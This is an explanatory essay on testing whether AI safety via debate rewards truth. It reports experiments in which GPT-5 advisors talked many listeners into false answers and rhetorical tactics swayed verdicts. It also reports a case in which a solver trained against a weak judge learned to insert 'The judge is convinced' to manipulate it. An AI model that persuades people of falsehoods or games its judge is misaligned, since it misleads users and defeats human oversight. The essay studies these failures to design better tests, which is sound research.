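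In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either another participant or GPT-5. It had 386 participants, of whom 263 were listeners whose last conversation counted in the main comparison. In that conversation the advisor always disagreed with the listener, and was right about half the time. The figures show how often the listener switched to the advisor's answer:

| Advisor | Defending the true answer | Defending the false answer | Advantage of truth |
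|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

People gained about twice as much from arguing the true side as GPT-5 did. Replacing a person with GPT-5 raised the true side's success rate by 13 points and the false side's by 30, which fits the pessimistic prediction. But each percentage comes from only 60 or 70 conversations, and the difference between the two advantages could easily be due to chance (p = .271). GPT-5's advantage from arguing the true side is only marginally distinguishable from zero (p = .060).

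The human advisors were ordinary participants, unlike the elite debaters in the policy experiments, and many did not know the subject. Even when defending the true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Their larger truth advantage therefore does not show how skilled, well-informed people would do.

In the 677 conversations with AI advisors from all four experiments combined, listeners who disagreed with the advisor switched 81% of the time when it defended the truth and 71% when it defended a falsehood. Truth's advantage was larger among more confident listeners, rising from about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer to about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

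Most of that difference came from listeners who had been right. According to the fitted model, an advisor could talk 82% of them out of the correct answer if they were 50% confident, but only 60% if they were 90% confident. Among listeners who had been wrong, the same increase in confidence reduced the advisor's success only from 83% to 77%. The advantage of truth therefore seems to have come largely from what the listeners already knew, and less from the advisor having a better case. This is discouraging for debate, which is meant to help judges with questions they know little about.

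The advisors had no opponent, and an opponent might have exposed some of the falsehoods. But even with an opponent, a debater can have an advantage unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found with 369 judges that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right.

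The experiments with advisors also show that a record of wrong answers made an advisor much less persuasive only when listeners found out the answers afterwards. In the first experiment, listeners learned after each conversation whether they had been right. By the fifth question, an AI advisor that had defended the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded 61% of them, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. The second experiment was the same except that nobody told the listeners the answers. The advisor that had always been wrong persuaded 89%, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

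## How to test whether winning tracks merit without an answer key

Researchers who can't check whether a verdict is correct can still change one thing about a debate and see whether the verdict changes. If the winner depends on who argues, how they phrase things or what the judge thought beforehand, winning is poor evidence of having the better answer. These tests are better at showing that a debate fails than that it works, because a verdict can stay the same in all of them and still be wrong.

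### Swapping the sides

Khan and colleagues averaged each debater's results over both sides, which cancels the effect of the side it argued. That effect is worth measuring when a question has no answer key.

Suppose a stronger debater meets a weaker one many times on a single question with two possible answers, X and Y. Let a be the stronger debater's win rate when it argues X, and b its win rate when it argues Y, both in percent. Then

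skill = (a + b)/2 − 50

side = (a − b)/2

Here are two invented cases, with the effects in percentage points:

| Stronger debater wins arguing X | Wins arguing Y | Skill adds | Side X adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 25 | 5 |
| 90% | 20% | 5 | 35 |

In the first case, the stronger debater usually wins whichever answer it defends, so the verdict mostly reflects who was arguing. In the second, X usually wins no matter who defends it. Between two equally skilled debaters, X would win about 55% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second. Detecting a small effect takes many debates. With 100 debates each way, the margin of error in the first case is about 6 points, so X's 5-point advantage could be chance.

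The side effect also limits the judge's accuracy. If X wins 55% of debates between equals, the judge is right 55% of the time if X is correct and 45% if Y is, so its accuracy can't exceed 55%. We can work out this limit without knowing the right answer. The same reasoning applies to a set of questions. In the simultaneous debates on moral questions, the judge picked its more frequent choice 84.5% of the time on average, so its accuracy could not have been higher than that even if every dilemma had a right answer.

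A developer could track this limit during training. If it falls toward 50%, the debates are becoming uninformative. A rise is harder to interpret, because it could come from better evidence for one side or from better appeals to what the judge already thinks.

### Changing something that should not matter

The same arithmetic can separate a rhetorical tactic from the side that uses it. Liu and colleagues generated debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use a tactic such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, and in another version gave the tactic to the other side. They fitted the equation

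log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

where X is 1 if side A uses the tactic, −1 if side B does and 0 if neither does. The term α captures how convincing side A is anyway, and β captures the tactic. Half the difference between the predictions for X = 1 and X = −1 gives the 8.6-point shift toward the side using the tactic. The culprit's identity does not enter the calculation, so researchers could do the same with a policy question.

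The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of an ordinary tactic, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six model judges. Recognizing the tactic may help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Their results on speaking order show why researchers need to make the swap within each question. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been easier.

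People can sometimes agree that a feature is irrelevant to a question without agreeing on the answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell give the example of an experiment in which two economists answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a white- or African American-sounding name. The names changed how often employers responded. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. Debates about such résumés could show whether argument weakens or strengthens the effect of the name.

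### Judges who start on opposite sides

A large side effect may only mean that the judge already agreed with X. As with the moral dilemmas, researchers can check by showing the same transcripts to judges who lean each way. Again, the cases are invented:

| X wins among judges who favoured X | X wins among judges who favoured Y | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 2.5 points |
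| 90% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

In the first case, the arguments persuade both groups to choose X. In the second, most judges keep the opinion they started with, so training debaters on their verdicts would mostly reward agreeing with whichever judges were available.

The COVID-19 debates of Rahman and colleagues show how much the strength of the initial opinion matters. Their judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before each debate:

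| Initial confidence | Right answer wins among judges who started right | Among judges who started wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 88% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 87% | 33% |

The difference between the two groups is about twice as large for confident judges, though the low-confidence figures seem to come from few debates. A researcher who recruited only people with weak opinions could conclude that the arguments decide the verdict, even though they would not for people with firm opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 is a more extreme case because it nearly always kept the belief Carro and colleagues assigned it.

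This test can't detect a mistake that all the judges share. In the invented city considering free buses, fares cover only 15% of the transit agency's budget. Suppose judges on both sides believe fares pay for most of the service. A debater who warns that the buses would stop running without fares might win with both groups, and the result would look like the first row of the invented cases. Using model judges with varied opinions may not solve the problem. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a finding that language models' errors are more than 60% correlated, so models that disagree about the policy may still share many misconceptions.

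### Checking the claims apart from the verdict

Fact-checkers could catch the mistake about fares. They should not know which side won, because the verdict might influence their ratings. If the win rate rose while accuracy fell, debaters would be getting more persuasive but less accurate, as happened with the models selected for persuasion on British policy issues.

Researchers could also test whether errors make a debater less likely to win. Suppose a debater says that ridership rose 30% in another city that dropped fares, and wins 70% of the time. The researchers change the figure to 60%, which is false, and let both sides debate the remaining rounds again. If the debater still wins 70% of the time, the researchers can read the transcripts to see whether the opponent is failing to expose the error or the judge is ignoring the correction.

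Reading the transcripts can reveal other tricks. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on mathematics with a weakened judge and no critic, the solver learned to add comments such as "The judge is convinced". A reader can recognize that as manipulation without being able to solve the problem.

Fact-checking still misses accurate claims that mislead through emphasis, and it can't rate value judgments.

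### Questions that events will settle

Forecasting questions have no answer key until the outcome is known. If two models debate whether a government will fall by July, nobody can leak the answer to the judge, and anyone can score the judge's verdict in July.

Experiments on AI and forecasting seem to have stopped short of this kind of judged, two-sided debate. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested something simpler. They gave groups of three models 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, all published after the models' training data ended. Each model made a forecast, read the forecasts and reasoning of the whole group, and then revised its own. Schneider and Schramm scored the median forecast by its log loss,

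−ln p

where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. When the group contained three different models with the same background information, the average loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481. That is like raising a typical p from 61% to 62%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The gain has a p-value of .017, but Schneider and Schramm made four such comparisons without correcting for the number, so it is weak evidence.

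*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* describes a proof by Choi, Zhu and Li that, under one mathematical model of belief, extra rounds of discussion do not raise expected correctness when every participant has the same information. The result may not apply to a judge who knows less than the debaters.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) is closer to consultancy, since 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could each consult an AI assistant. One assistant gave high-quality advice, while the researchers designed another to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. People with either assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. With only six questions, a single one can change the results considerably. Without one unusual question, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the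 flawed one. Even the flawed advice helped, so a rise in accuracy does not show that people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

A judged version of the test would need far more resolved questions, because unlikely things happen and a judge can follow the better argument and still be wrong. Researchers would need about 200 to distinguish a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.

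Policy questions are also hard to check because events usually test only the policy that the government chooses. If the city keeps its fares, nobody will learn how many trips free buses would have added. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a way around a similar limit in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Its market could settle a question using evidence that participants submit, without waiting for an event. But as in debate, someone would still have to make sure that the market rewards sound evidence and not just persuasive evidence.

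### Mixing in questions with known answers

Researchers can also mix in questions with known answers, without telling the debaters or judges which ones they are. If a judge gets many of these wrong, there is little reason to trust that judge's other verdicts.

Irving and Askell held an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, with one expert lying. The layperson present picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never corrected the misunderstanding because they hadn't noticed it. Since Irving and Askell knew the right answer, they could spot a fault in the format that might also have affected questions without a known answer. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

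Success is less informative. If a judge gets 32 of 40 hidden questions right, the true rate for such questions is probably between 65% and 90%, but the rate for the other questions could be quite different. Questions with known answers tend to have good evidence and rarely depend on values, and judges may care less about them. Capable debaters might also recognize these questions and argue more honestly when they expect someone to check. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer between subjects. They hope skill in evaluating arguments transfers better, but leave this to experiment.

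The hidden questions should therefore resemble the real ones as closely as possible. For the debate about bus fares, researchers might use obscure transport policies from other cities whose results are known. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking for two conditions before using debate on a new kind of task, the same two that distinguished the successful pairings on code and logic. Researchers need known answers to measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, but they can read the judge's reasoning on any question to see whether it verifies critiques.

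### Should researchers use questions that nobody can score?

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen candidate COVID-19 claims against six criteria, one of which was that a claim contain facts people can verify with reliable sources. They then selected 121 claims by hand. They applied the verifiability criterion to their own experiment, but Carro and colleagues, in their 2025 study of moral and opinion questions, treat it as a general objection to work like their own.

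The argument for testing debate on questions with known answers goes back to Irving and Askell. They want to use debate where developers have no other source of truth, since developers who had one could train on it directly. But without a known answer, researchers cannot measure whether debate led to the correct one. Irving and Askell therefore list known answers as the first requirement for an experiment, and suggest starting with simple, verifiable subjects.

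Carro and colleagues reply that if developers are going to train models with debate, researchers should test it in all kinds of settings, including moral ones, because poor training signals there could make models more sycophantic or biased. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise points out that many tasks people care about are inherently subjective or fuzzy, so people have to verify the outputs.

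The reply is a convincing reason to look for failures, such as the advantage of speaking second, which Carro and colleagues found without an answer key. It is a much weaker reason to claim success, because their evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie still has other explanations.

### An experiment on free buses

A small experiment could combine these tests on the question of whether the invented city should make its buses free. The researchers recruit 240 judges, half of whom favour free buses and half of whom oppose them. They ask about this policy specifically, because general political attitudes may be a poor guide. One debater has had training to win and the other has not. Each side of the question goes to the trained debater in half of the debates, and both debaters write their turns simultaneously. Each judge reads one debate, which puts 60 judges in each cell of this table.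 The figures show how often free buses might win:

| Judge's initial opinion | Trained debater argues for free buses | Untrained debater argues for free buses |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 90% | 70% |
| Against | 50% | 30% |

Free buses win 60% of the time overall, so the side adds 10 points to an even split. They win 70% with the trained debater and 50% with the untrained one, so skill also adds 10 points, half the difference. The judge's initial opinion adds 20 points, half the difference between 80% and 40%. Each estimate has a margin of error of at least 5 or 6 points. On these results, the verdict depends more on the judge's initial opinion than on the case for either policy.

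The researchers could adapt a method from *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) to find out what the judges disagree about. A model scripts a debate between two forecasters who give an event very different probabilities, and each exchange makes their disagreement more specific. The model then restates the main disagreements as neutral factual questions. In this case, one question might be whether free fares would add more than 10 million trips a year. The judges answer these questions before and after the debate, and fact-checkers rate the debaters' claims without seeing the verdicts.

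Each judge also reads a debate about an old transport policy with a known result. Another debate is about whether ridership will rise by a fifth in a different city that has already decided to drop its fares, so that forecast can be checked whatever this city does. So few forecasts would provide only a spot check, and the researchers would need to repeat the exercise across many cities to measure accuracy.

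They should also repeat the test after training the debaters for longer, since unpractised debaters may be bad at lying. If more training makes skill affect the verdicts more and the side affect them less, the verdicts are becoming less informative about the policy.

The judges' answers to the factual questions help interpret the 20 points that come from their initial opinions. If supporters and opponents still disagree about how many trips free buses would add, better evidence might bring their verdicts together. If they agree on the facts but their verdicts still split by initial opinion, they probably disagree about how much poor riders' savings should matter relative to traffic and clean air.
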